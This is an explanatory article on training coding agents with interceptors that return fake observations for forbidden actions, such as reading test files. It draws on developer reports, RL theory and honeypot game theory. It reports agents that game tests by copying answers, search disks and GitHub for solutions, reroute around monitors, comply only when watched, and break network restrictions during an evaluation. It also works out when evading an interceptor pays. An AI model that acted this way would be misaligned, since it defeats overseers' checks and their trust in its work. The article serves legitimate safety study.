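# What agents learn when forbidden actions return fake observations during training

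## How a training environment fakes the result of a forbidden action

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code with little supervision. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and an automatic test scores each attempt. Agents sometimes score well without doing the task, for instance by copying the answer from a file that the rules put off limits. Some developers respond by intercepting the forbidden action and returning a made-up result, called a fake observation, after which the attempt continues. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5.2 model this way. The fake observation keeps the answer from the agent, but it is much less clear what the agent learns, because a convincing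 fake contains no sign that the action was forbidden.

### Reinforcement learning for a coding agent

The language model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model's reply may include a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory. If it does, the harness runs the command, adds the output (the observation) to the history, and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. A rollout is one complete attempt, with all its actions and observations.

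Most tasks come from public software projects. Developers take a bug report and the fix that the project's programmers wrote, then restore the code to its state before the fix. They keep tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The agent gets the bug report and the old code, and its reward depends on whether its version passes the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes building such tasks automatically from GitHub, with pass or fail as the reward. The method scales to huge numbers of rollouts because no person has to judge the work.

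A common way of turning rewards into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of the same task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives a sense of the scale: 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 rollouts in a batch. In the simplest version, each rollout receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the average of its group:

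Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the passing rollouts more likely and everything it wrote in the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

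Basic GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, so a pointless command in a successful attempt gets as much reinforcement as the edit that fixed the bug. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that observations influence what the model writes next, but that training does not make the observations themselves more or less likely. A fake observation therefore affects learning only through the agent's later actions and their effect on whether the rollout passes.

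### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the training reward without doing the intended task. Passing the tests is a stand-in for a correct repair. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking in general to the gap between such stand-ins and what developers want.

In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, the agent works in a directory with a problem statement, an unfinished solution, a testing script and a file called test_cases.json, which lists inputs and expected outputs. Instead of writing a program that computes the outputs, the agent can cheat by copying them from the file and writing a program that returns the right one for each listed input. This program passes every listed test but fails on other inputs, so the benchmark also tests it on cases the agent never sees. If a training environment had no hidden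 cases, the cheating rollout would earn full reward, and the update would make the agent more likely to open the file next time.

Researchers disagree about when reading a file becomes cheating. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) lets the agent read the test files and counts it as cheating only if the agent edits them or hard-codes their contents. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hides the correct answer in the file system and counts any read of it as a hack. An interceptor that withholds file contents has to treat the read itself as a violation, because it acts before the agent can use them.

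Real software projects give agents more ways to cheat than a single file does. The version history may still contain the later repair, or the agent may be able to download the repair. Before its developers added defences, *LEGO-RL* (2026) recorded agents reading version history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and editing test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. In the Qwen Team's training data, rollouts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, against 60% for all rollouts. Rollouts that searched a version history already cleaned of later repairs passed slightly less often than average. The searching did not necessarily cause this, since agents may turn to it when a task is already going badly. Gui found that attempts to cheat were concentrated on the harder problems, usually after an honest effort had stalled.

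### One interception, step by step

Suppose that the rules forbid opening the test file, and that an agent, after two failed repairs, issues a command to print it.

1. The harness receives the command before anything runs. A filter compares it with a list of suspicious patterns, such as the names of test files or the addresses of code-hosting sites.
2. The filter finds a match and passes the command to a second language model, which judges whether the agent is really looking for the answer.
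3. The judge says yes. The interceptor withholds the real result, either by never running the command or by throwing its output away.
4. The interceptor supplies a fake, which the harness adds to the history exactly where the real output would have gone. The fake could be an empty line, a "file not found" message, or an invented list of test cases with wrong outputs.
5. The agent carries on from there. When it finishes, the genuine tests determine the reward, and the update covers the whole rollout, forbidden command included.

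The second check exists because crude filters raise many false alarms. *FrogNano* (2026) applied deliberately broad rules to 2,499 rollouts and flagged 546 as suspicious, of which 31 were real hacks. The rules flagged ordinary debugging with version history and the addition of legitimate new tests. A false alarm does more harm when the environment fakes a result than when it refuses the action, because an honest agent can work around a refusal but may base its repair on invented output.

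The interceptor also misses some forbidden actions, and these return the real answer and the reward that follows. Its recall is the share of forbidden actions it catches.

Even when the environment correctly intercepts a forbidden command, training can make that command either more or less likely. If the agent believes the invented test cases and hard-codes them, its code fails the real tests and the update makes the forbidden command less likely. But the agent may instead ignore the invented cases and repair the bug properly. Then the rollout passes, and the update reinforces the forbidden command along with the repair, although the command contributed nothing. The net effect over many thousands of rollouts depends on how often each outcome occurs and on how much reward the agent earns from forbidden commands that the environment fails to intercept.

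### Other ways to respond

A developer who detects or expects cheating has several other options, which differ in what the agent sees during the rollout and what goes into the training update afterwards.

| Response | What the agent sees | What reaches the update |
|---|---|---|
| Fake observation | A false result that looks real | The reward the finished rollout earns |
| Explicit block | An open refusal | The reward the finished rollout earns |
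| Ending the rollout | Nothing further | A failure, or nothing if the developer discards the rollout |
| Deducting reward | The real result | A reduced reward |
| Dropping the rollout from training | The real result | Nothing |
| Removing the opportunity beforehand | A genuine absence | The reward the finished rollout earns |

When an environment explicitly blocks an action, the agent can see that the action is forbidden there. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open coding model, describes intercepting commands and returning explicit feedback so that the agent can continue without the forbidden material. The refusal gives the agent a reason to return to honest work immediately, but it also reveals which commands trigger the filter, which a convincing fake result would hide.

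When a forbidden action ends the rollout, the agent learns only from the reward that such attempts gain it nothing. Ending the rollout also discards any honest work in it. According to The Decoder, Zhipu AI said it preferred dummy responses because aborted rollouts can destabilise the model.

Deducting reward lowers the score of a successful cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* sets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero before it recalculates the group average. Suppose one of the four passing rollouts in the earlier example had used the test file. The average would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19, and the cheating rollout's advantage would go from +0.75 to −0.19, so training would discourage the cheat.

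Dropping the same rollout would leave 15, with an average of 0.20, and the agent would learn neither to repeat the hack nor to avoid it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) calls this screening and classes it as a weaker signal than a penalty.

When developers remove the opportunity for a forbidden action, the agent learns only that the answer is not there. *LEGO-RL* withholds the test files until grading. Xiaomi's developers deleted build logs, leftover patches and later versions of the code, then had a separate "hack agent" look for anything they had missed, and repeated the process until it found no working exploit. The Qwen Team argues that such cleaning is necessary but insufficient, because improving agents find shortcuts that nobody anticipated. An agent can't tell a deleted file from a fake "file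 not found" message, so a fake that only reports a missing file should teach roughly what removal teaches. If faking has distinctive effects, they should come from fakes that return false answers.

These measures combine easily. *IQuest-Q1* describes cleaning the environment first, blocking what remains during the rollout and dropping confirmed hacks at the end.

### What the agent could learn

To find out what an agent has learned, researchers would put it in a new environment with an unfamiliar task, a file of test cases it can read and no interceptor, and record what it does.

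Avoidance means that the agent has stopped attempting the forbidden action. In the new environment, it would leave the file alone and work on the task, even when the task is hard and using the file would have solved it. Easy tasks reveal little about what the agent has learned, because it rarely needs to cheat on them. The agent may also avoid the action only in environments that resemble its training environment, which testing it in varied environments would reveal.

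With discounting, the agent still attempts the forbidden action but ignores results that look fake. It would open the answer file, perhaps check a few of the listed outputs against the problem statement, and use them if they matched. Without an interceptor, they would match and the cheating would succeed. An experimenter could confirm discounting by planting a genuine answer file that looks suspicious and a false one that looks real, then seeing which the agent uses.

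Rerouting is learning forms of the forbidden action that the interceptor misses. An agent that used to print the file directly might write a short script that opens it under another name. In the new environment, rerouting would show up as the agent reaching the file indirectly even though the direct path was open. Agents have many paths to try. When models found nothing in the ordinary version history, Gui watched them search its raw storage and then the whole disk. Wong and colleagues study a similar behavior, which they call monitor evasion, where the model learns to respond in ways that make a cheating detector less accurate.

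The remaining possibility is that training does not change the agent's disposition to cheat. The agent would open the file as often as before, with the same direct command, and use what it found. On a single trial with a genuine file, this behavior looks the same as discounting.

All of these tests depend on counting attempts as well as successes. Gui's study shows that this can be done. Nine models worked on 20 hard tasks, three times each, in an environment that could not leak the answers, and their commands showed that nearly all of them still looked for the answers. Gui attributes the habit to earlier training in environments that did leak. That is an inference, since the study examined finished models and not their training, but it is at least evidence that models can keep searching for answers when they gain nothing by it.

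### Honeypots

Computer security has a much longer history of giving false results to intruders. A honeypot is a fake computer, service or file that defenders set up to attract attackers and record what they do. One common kind accepts remote logins with a weak password, then shows the intruder an invented file system and answers each command with made-up output. Like the designer of an interceptor, the defender must produce replies convincing enough that the other side carries on. Attackers have had years to adapt. Much like the agent, they can give up, distrust what they find, or get in by a route that nobody is watching. They have also learned to fingerprint honeypots, which means telling them from real systems by their characteristic flaws. The comparison is loose, though, because a human attacker who suspects a trap can reason about it, warn others and pick another target, whereas an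 agent in training has to stay with its task, and any lasting change in its behaviour comes from the reward at the end.

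## What theory predicts the agent will learn

Reinforcement learning makes a forbidden command more common if rollouts that issue it earn more reward, on average, than comparable rollouts that don't, and less common if they earn less. What the agent learns from a fake observation should therefore depend on a few success rates, as a small worked example shows. Real training is much messier than the example, but most theoretical work on agents that face imperfect monitors or decoys relies on the same kind of comparison.

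### A worked example

Suppose that honest work passes the tests on 40% of rollouts (h = 0.40) and that an agent with the real leaked answer passes on 95% (s = 0.95). The interceptor's recall is q. After an interception, the agent still passes with probability u. An attempt pays, in the sense of earning more than honest work, when

(1 − q)s + qu > h

which is the same as

q < (s − h) / (s − u)

The numerator, here 0.55, is the gain from an attempt that gets through. The denominator is the difference between getting the real answer and getting intercepted.

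An agent that trusts a fake observation almost always fails the real tests. If u = 0.05, attempts are worthwhile only while recall is below 0.55/0.90, or 61%. An agent that recognises the fake ignores it and returns to honest work after losing a little time. If u = 0.38, attempts are worthwhile while recall is below 0.55/0.57, or 96%. An open refusal leaves the agent in the same position as a recognised fake, so the threshold is again 96%.

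Deducting 1 from the reward for each interception has a much larger effect. This lowers the reward after an interception from 0.38 to −0.62, and attempts no longer increase the expected reward once recall reaches 35%.

| After an interception | Average reward | Attempts pay below a recall of | Pressure against attempting at perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent trusts the fake | 0.05 | 61% | 0.35 |
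| The agent recognises the fake and works honestly | 0.38 | 96% | 0.02 |
| The agent meets an open refusal and works honestly | 0.38 | 96% | 0.02 |
| The same refusal, with a penalty of 1 | −0.62 | 35% | 1.02 |

The last column is the gap between honest work and an attempt that the interceptor is certain to catch. The gap is 0.35 for the trusting agent but only 0.02 for the agent that recognises fakes. Because each rollout either passes or fails, small gaps are hard to detect. The larger gap reaches twice its standard error with about 10 rollouts of each kind, while the smaller one needs about 4,800 of each. A big training run produces that many, so the weak pressure against attempts has some effect, but a slight advantage to the attempt could cancel it. For instance, if a realistic fake showed the agent the format of the tests and raised u to 0.42, attempts would do better than honest work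 even at perfect recall.

A fake deters more than a refusal only if the agent believes fakes often enough. At 80% recall, attempts by an agent that believes every fake pass 23% of the time, compared with 49% for an agent that recognises every fake. Fakes and refusals deter equally when the agent believes about 36% of the fakes it meets.

Training also changes how often the agent recognises fakes. Among intercepted rollouts, recognising the fake raises the pass rate from 5% to 38%, so training reinforces recognition while discouraging the attempt. If attempts become rare first, the agent sees few fakes and has little chance to learn to recognise them. But if it learns to recognise them early enough, attempts begin to increase its expected reward and it keeps making them. The same environment, with the same 80% recall, could therefore lead to avoidance in one run and discounting in another.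 A model that is already good at recognising fakes would start training past the break-even point, where attempts increase expected reward.

The agent learns to reroute only if some attempts get through. If the interceptor catches every form of the forbidden command every time, the agent gains nothing by switching between them. Suppose instead that it catches 95% of direct reads of the test file but only 30% of reads through a script. For a trusting agent, a direct read leads to a pass about 10% of the time and a scripted read 68% of the time, against 40% for honest work. If only 5% of attempts use a script at first, overall recall is 92%, which seems well above the threshold. But training favours scripted reads, and as they take over, recall falls towards 30%. A developer who measures recall only at the start of training would miss this, because the outcome depends on recall on the least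 protected route the agent can find.

### How credit reaches the forbidden command

The agent in this example can learn to use a command more often, if the command raises reward on average, without calculating anything, knowing the interceptor's recall or even caring about reward. This is because training strengthens whatever came before reward. A rule called credit assignment determines how much of a rollout's success or failure goes to each thing the agent did. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes an AI that training has reinforced for dealing with trash, and that knows pressing a certain button would trigger reinforcement. The essay argues that the AI has no reason to press the button, because training strengthened its thoughts about trash, not about reinforcement. If it did press the button, though, credit assignment would make it press the button more in future.

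Basic GRPO gives the forbidden command the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. For example, a group of 16 rollouts at perfect recall might contain 8 that attempt the cheat, recognise the fake and return to honest work, and 8 that work honestly throughout. On average, 39% of the group passes, so a rollout that attempts the cheat has an advantage of +0.61 if it then repairs the bug and −0.39 if it fails. These outcomes happen 38% and 62% of the time, so the forbidden command's average advantage is 0.38 × 0.61 − 0.62 × 0.39, or about −0.01.

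So the credit is right on average but wrong in more than a third of individual cases. When the average is this close to zero, a run of lucky repairs can temporarily make the agent more likely to issue the command, and any small benefit from the attempt can do so permanently. In some experiments, language models hacked more often even though only honest outcomes earned reward.

A developer can mask the forbidden command by leaving its tokens (the units of text the model writes) out of the update while training on the rest of the rollout. An honest repair then no longer reinforces the attempt. But masking also removes the discouragement when the rollout fails, and for an agent that trusts fakes, this discouragement is the whole benefit of using them. Masking the command only in rollouts with a positive advantage would keep the discouragement. In the group above, the average push would go from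 −0.01 to −0.24. This works like a penalty, and it would also discourage innocent commands that the interceptor flagged by mistake.

When every rollout in a group attempts the cheat, the group gives no information about how honest work would have scored. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so if all 16 rollouts issue the same forbidden command, their effects on that command's probability cancel exactly. The update still reinforces whatever distinguishes the rollouts that pass, which are mostly those in which the interceptor missed the attempt or the agent recognised the fake. At 80% recall, interceptor misses account for 83% of a trusting agent's passes. Such a group therefore teaches rerouting and discounting, but not avoidance.

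This is common when the habit is strong. If an agent attempts the cheat in 95% of rollouts, 44% of groups of 16 contain no honest rollout, and at 99% the figure is 85%. In a simple model where the agent attempts with probability p and an attempt earns V on average, the pressure on the log-odds of attempting is

p(1 − p)(V − h)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent attempts the forbidden action half the time and about 0.01 when it does so 99% of the time, so the pressure on a near-universal habit is about 25 times weaker. The pressure is just as weak when the agent attempts the action 1% of the time, so an interceptor has little effect on a cheat the agent rarely tries.

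### Agents whose actions the environment changes

Before developers used fake observations on coding agents, researchers studied a related situation in which a supervisor or safety device replaces the agent's chosen action. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines which learning algorithms adapt to such interference and which ignore it.

The modified-action Markov decision process extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, an agent in some state chooses an action according to its policy, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The modified version adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because this function depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who checks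 what the agent would do in other states before letting it act.

An agent could adapt by steering towards states where the interference is weaker, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. It could also choose actions that don't trigger the interference, or shape its policy to look harmless to an overseer. Whether training favours any of these responses depends on what the algorithm optimises.

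- Reward maximisation compares whole policies by the reward they really earn. Evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and keep the better ones, work this way. These algorithms can adapt in both ways.
- Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. When a supervisor replaces an action, the estimate that changes is the one for the replacement, so the agent never learns that choosing the original leads to trouble. Langlois and Everitt prove that the result is the best policy for an environment with no interference at all, provided that training keeps visiting every combination of state and action.
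- Sarsa estimates the value of the policy that the agent is following, and it has two natural versions here. Virtual Sarsa bases its updates on the next action that the agent's own policy would choose, and it ignores the interference just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the environment executed. It accounts for interference in later steps but not in the current one, so it can learn to avoid supervised states.

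The experiments in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* show the difference. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks its policy and aborts the task, with a penalty of 3, if the policy would exploit the flaw in simulation.

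Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept aborting their attempts. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation instead and exploited the flaw there, where no one intervened. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

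The finding that some algorithms ignore interference does not carry over to fake observations. In the model's terms, a fake observation leaves the agent's action unchanged in the history and changes only what follows it. The paper discusses this distinction for a grid world in which an agent can drink whisky that makes its later movements random. Q-learning drinks the whisky because it treats the random movements as its own choices. If it recorded the agent's intended movements instead, it would learn that they no longer work after drinking and would avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, algorithms of every class should learn what follows a forbidden command when the environment returns a fake observation.

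GRPO needs separate treatment because it descends from REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that fits none of these classes. The paper tests REINFORCE once, in a game with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favours actions to which the policy gives low probability. Evolution strategies learned to exploit this and earned 0.55 on average. REINFORCE split its policy almost evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning's −0.46. The paper leaves a precise account of REINFORCE to future work. This gap matters less for fake observations, because GRPO updates on the commands the agent actually wrote and the reward it earned. For GRPO, the interceptor is part of the environment, so training favours whatever earns the most there, including routes that the interceptor misses.

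A developer could restore something like Q-learning's indifference to the interceptor by rewriting the training record, such as by replacing the forbidden command with a harmless one before the update. Masking partly restores it. But an indifferent agent keeps trying to cheat. Langlois and Everitt see an advantage in this, because the flaw in the reward stays visible to the overseer, whereas evolution strategies learned to hide it. The advantage is small for a developer who plans to use the agent without an interceptor, since the attempts would then succeed. They also mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter, which is a clear case of rerouting.

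### Monitors that miss some violations

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) treats detection as a change in the agent's reward. The agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. It gains by breaking the rule when doing so brings more expected reward, after penalties, than keeping it. In the worked example, if a penalised agent keeps the real answer, this condition is s − qP > h, where s and h are the expected rewards for breaking and keeping the rule before penalties, q is the monitor's recall, and P is the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the agent gains by breaking the rule when recall is below 55%. A fake observation deters the agent as much as a penalty of 0.90 if the agent believes it, and as much as a penalty of 0.57 if the agent recognises it as fake.

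Baum is mainly concerned with how the agent comes to treat the rule. A rule against opening the test file is evidence that the developer wants a real repair. If breaking the rule increases expected reward, reward optimisation can favour treating the rule as an obstacle to get around. Optimisation can also favour motivated reasoning, even when the reward does not depend directly on the reasoning. GRPO, for example, would reinforce any argument in a successful rollout that reading the test file was just ordinary debugging. Baum adds that further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, and that improving the monitor helps but does not remove the incentive. However, the incentive would disappear if the developer could keep recall above the threshold on every route, because violations would then not increase expected reward.

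Even then, training would not show that the agent had learned the rule itself. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) compares a policy that always complies with one that complies only where training would register a violation. Its example is an email agent that must keep messages confidential while negotiating a deal. Both policies keep the messages private and earn the same reward where training registers violations, but where it misses them, the conditional policy forwards a message, closes the deal and earns more. Behaviour outside training does not affect reward. Training can therefore favour the conditional policy but never the one that always complies.

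If an interceptor catches every attempt to open test files during training, an agent that opens them only where no interceptor is running earns the same reward as one that never opens them. The two agents would also produce identical training records. Baum and colleagues do not claim that training will produce the first, conditional policy. They accept that other features of the method may make one policy more likely, but argue that no record of behaviour can confirm this. For rules that no gain should outweigh, they recommend making violations impossible. In a coding environment, this means removing the test files or blocking access to them wherever the agent works, including after training.

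The argument is sound but incomplete, because two policies that earn the same reward are not necessarily equally likely to be learned. The conditional policy requires a cue to whether an interceptor is present. If training offers no such cue, the agent has no opportunity to learn the distinction there, though it may later learn it from other training or work it out for itself.

Task difficulty also affects whether cheating is worthwhile. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models a penalty on detected cheating as a form of natural selection. On tasks that the system is confident it can solve, the penalty can restore honest work. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if concealment reduces reward by less than the penalty it avoids and concealed cheating still yields more reward than honest work. On unsolvable tasks, if cheating and concealment reduce reward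 very little, only near-certain detection deters concealment.

The worked example shows a similar pattern. Gui found that agents mostly try to cheat after an honest effort has stalled, when their chance of honest success is well below average. If that chance is 15%, even an agent that trusts every fake benefits from attempting to cheat at up to 89% recall, compared with 61% before. If the task is unsolvable and believing a fake guarantees failure, attempts benefit the agent at any recall below 100%, because it would fail without cheating.

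Hochberg finds that training need not favour concealment if developers remove the gains from cheating or reward a system for admitting that it can't solve a task. Fake observations remove those gains, while a reward for admitting failure gives the agent something to lose by cheating. If an honest report of failure earned 0.20 on the unsolvable task, attempts to cheat would stop being worthwhile at 79% recall, with no change to the interceptor.

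Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, reach a similar recommendation from the economics of law enforcement. In the standard result from that field, misconduct stops when the expected sanction exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if sanctions are large. They find that this works for AI agents if the evidence survives attempts at concealment and agents cannot learn in advance which episodes the overseer will audit. When agents can erase the evidence, the overseer has to deter misconduct by lowering the gain, for example by giving credit for stopping, or by making concealment harder. Stronger auditing also leaves the remaining violations better hidden.

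This reasoning has been applied to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' task was to exploit particular vulnerabilities and submit the answer strings they found. Many already had the strings by unauthorised means, but they kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on whether they had used the intended vulnerability and wanted to defeat it. The grader made no such check. The incident concerns agents that reason about oversight during a task, so it is only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning teaches, but it shows that expecting a check can lead agents to conceal forbidden actions as well as to refrain from them.

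Penalties also fall on innocent agents, a drawback that fakes partly share. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models competition among AI systems, some of which comply while others only appear aligned or escape evaluation. Complying systems can still be penalised by mistake, but the others avoid penalties altogether. Too large a penalty therefore favours appearing aligned or escaping, and under some conditions no penalty of any size favours genuine compliance.

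The same effect appears if we add to the worked example a kind of cheating that the interceptor never notices and that succeeds 35% of the time. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time, so it is the better choice. But if the interceptor wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts and each flag subtracts 1 from the reward, honest work earns an average of only 0.30, and the unnoticed cheating becomes the better choice. Mistakenly returning a fake observation to an honest agent would have a similar but smaller effect, because it would spoil some honest repairs.

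Weak penalties have the opposite problem, since theory generally predicts that small differences in reward deter little. Wong and colleagues found evidence consistent with this in experiments on language models. They measured the size of the monitor's penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps, and runs with relatively larger penalties ended with less reward hacking (a correlation of −0.65).

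### Decoys as signals

The 96% threshold for discounting holds only if the agent ignores every fake answer and uses every real one, which requires it to tell them apart. Game theorists who study honeypots have examined what happens when attackers can't tell real from fake.

*A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) uses a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other decides how to act on it. The defender of a network knows which computers are honeypots, and can disguise a honeypot as a normal system or a normal system as a honeypot. The attacker sees only the disguise. The paper derives the game's perfect Bayesian equilibria, which are combinations of strategies and beliefs where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone and the attacker updates its beliefs rationally.

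An interceptor that produces convincing fakes makes a real leak and a fake look the same. Sending the same message in both cases is called pooling, and the receiver can't use the message to tell the cases apart. The agent can rely only on how common fakes are. If the interceptor catches a share q of attempts (its recall), the same share of the answer files the agent opens is fake. In the worked example, the agent passes with probability 0.95 − 0.90q if it uses the file's contents and 0.38 if it ignores them, so using them is better only when recall is below 63%.

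When the agent can't tell fakes from real leaks, attempts yield more reward than honest work only if recall is below 61%. This threshold is the same for a trusting agent and a sceptical one. Distrust doesn't help because an agent that ignores the fakes has to ignore the real answers too, and its attempts then yield 0.38, slightly less than honest work.

Discounting and avoidance lead to nearly the same behavior if the fakes pass any check the agent can make, recall exceeds 63%, and the agent can't tell environments that contain an interceptor from those that don't. An agent that has learned to distrust all answer files may still open one, but it won't use the contents, and it will also ignore any real leak it finds later. The only difference is the time it wastes opening the file, so training slightly discourages the habit.

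Fakes usually leave some evidence. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, add a detector to the signalling game. It raises an alarm with probability β when the sender deceives and with probability α when the sender is honest. The detector can stand for a tool that the receiver uses or for clues that the sender can't help giving. The receiver combines the alarm with its prior belief by Bayes' rule. If the sender pools and a share q of files are fake, the probability that a file is fake after an alarm is

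βq / (βq + α(1 − q))

A coding agent can check for fakes by comparing a few of the listed outputs with the examples in the problem statement. Suppose this check identifies 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real files. An agent that uses only files that pass the check, and otherwise returns to honest work, benefits from attempts up to 76% recall. This threshold rises to 91% if the check identifies 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real files, and to the original 96% if the check makes no errors.

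| The agent's ability to tell fakes from real answers | Attempts pay below a recall of |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Exposes 60% of fakes, doubts 10% of real files | 76% |
| Exposes 90% of fakes, doubts 5% of real files | 91% |
| Perfect | 96% |

Pawlick and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which the sender's messages fully reveal the truth, since the sender wants the receiver to guess wrong. They also find that detectors with a high rate of true alarms encourage more honest messages than detectors with a low rate of false alarms. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) showed, with an earlier version of the model, that evidence always benefits the deceived player and forces the deceiver to be truthful most of the time. These results about honesty transfer poorly to an interceptor because they depend on a sender that chooses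 its messages strategically, whereas an interceptor follows fixed rules and fakes the result of every forbidden action it catches.

Both studies report that detection sometimes benefits the deceiver too. The worked example shows one way this could happen. At 70% recall with no detector, the agent does best to ignore every file, so no fake deceives it. With the check that exposes 60% of fakes, a file that passes has only a 51% chance of being fake, so the agent uses it, and the 40% of fakes that the check misses deceive the agent. That would suit a defender who wants intruders to act on false information. A developer who wants the agent to stop cheating is worse off, because attempts now pass 44% of the time and are worthwhile again.

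The effect of evidence also depends on how common decoys are. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) finds that a honeypot game has three kinds of equilibrium, depending on the share of honeypots in the network. The agent with the 60% check has three similar ranges. Below 22% recall, it does best to use every file, even those that fail the check. Between 22% and 80% it should follow the check, and above 80% it should ignore every file. The paper also models players who repeatedly update their beliefs and respond to what they have seen. If the share of honeypots starts close enough to the defender's optimum, play settles on the equilibrium that is best for the defender. Reinforcement learning resembles this process, but the proof is for a particular learning rule and does not cover GRPO.

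The games also treat the probability that a deception leaves evidence as fixed. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) explains that neither player controls this probability and the sender can only anticipate it. Training can change it, because recognising a fake raises the model's chance of passing, so the model can get better at spotting them. Fakes that are indistinguishable at first may become recognisable, especially if one program generates them all in the same style. As the agent learns that style, the threshold rises from 61% towards 96%, and an interceptor whose recall was high enough at the start may no longer deter attempts.

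## What AI developers report from their training runs

AI developers describe the safeguards they use in training and the new forms of cheating they then find. They seldom isolate the effect of one safeguard, because a company training a product usually applies several at once. Of the developers compared here, only Z.ai reports returning fake results. The others openly refuse forbidden actions, deduct reward or remove leaked answers. Some of them also report cheating rates, but Z.ai's launch post does not.

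### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at the time.

Z.ai's launch post, *GLM-5.2: Built for Long-Horizon Tasks* (June 2026), reports that GLM-5.2 showed more potential hacking during training than the previous model, GLM-5.1. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 downloaded solution code from GitHub with curl, a command-line download tool, and searched the file system for hidden evaluation files. It also chained commands to find the secret test cases and then feed them into a script that produced the solution.

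Z.ai responded by checking every tool call with a two-stage interceptor like the one in the earlier step-by-step example. The first stage is a rule-based filter designed for high recall, and the second is a language-model judge designed for precision, so that legitimate calls go through. If the judge confirms that a call is cheating, the call returns dummy information.

The module catches an attempt only if the filter flags it and the judge confirms it, so its recall is the product of the two stages' recall. If, hypothetically, the filter flagged 95% of real attempts and the judge confirmed 90% of those, the module would catch about 86%. In the worked example, that is enough to deter an agent that believes the fake observations, for which attempts stop being worthwhile at 61% recall, but not one that recognises them, for which the threshold is 96%. Chained commands make high recall harder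 to reach because each command can look like ordinary work. For example, an agent might list a directory and then run a script, which is harmless unless the script reads a hidden test file.

Z.ai said it chose this design because aborting rollouts caused instability, and it did not present the dummy information as a way of teaching honesty. Its reason explains why it stopped aborting rollouts, but not why it returned dummy output instead of an error message, which would also have kept the rollout going. "Dummy" could also mean anything from an empty string to a plausible set of invented tests, and only something like the invented tests could deter forbidden actions more than an open refusal would.

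GLM-5.2's training also differed from the GRPO runs discussed earlier. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the team switched to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In PPO, a second model called the critic estimates how well an attempt will turn out, and training compares the attempt with that estimate instead of with other attempts at the same task. This shouldn't change whether training makes a forbidden command more or less likely on average, but it may change which actions get the credit or blame. If the critic learns to recognise fake observations, its estimate can drop as soon as one appears. Depending on the settings, most of the blame then goes to the command that triggered the fake, and a lucky repair later in the rollout does less to reinforce that command.

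The launch post includes no cheating rate from after Z.ai introduced the module and no comparison with a run that lacked it. The post is good evidence that a leading developer has trained a strong model with fake observations, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 stopped trying to cheat, learned to ignore the dummy information or found calls that the filter missed.

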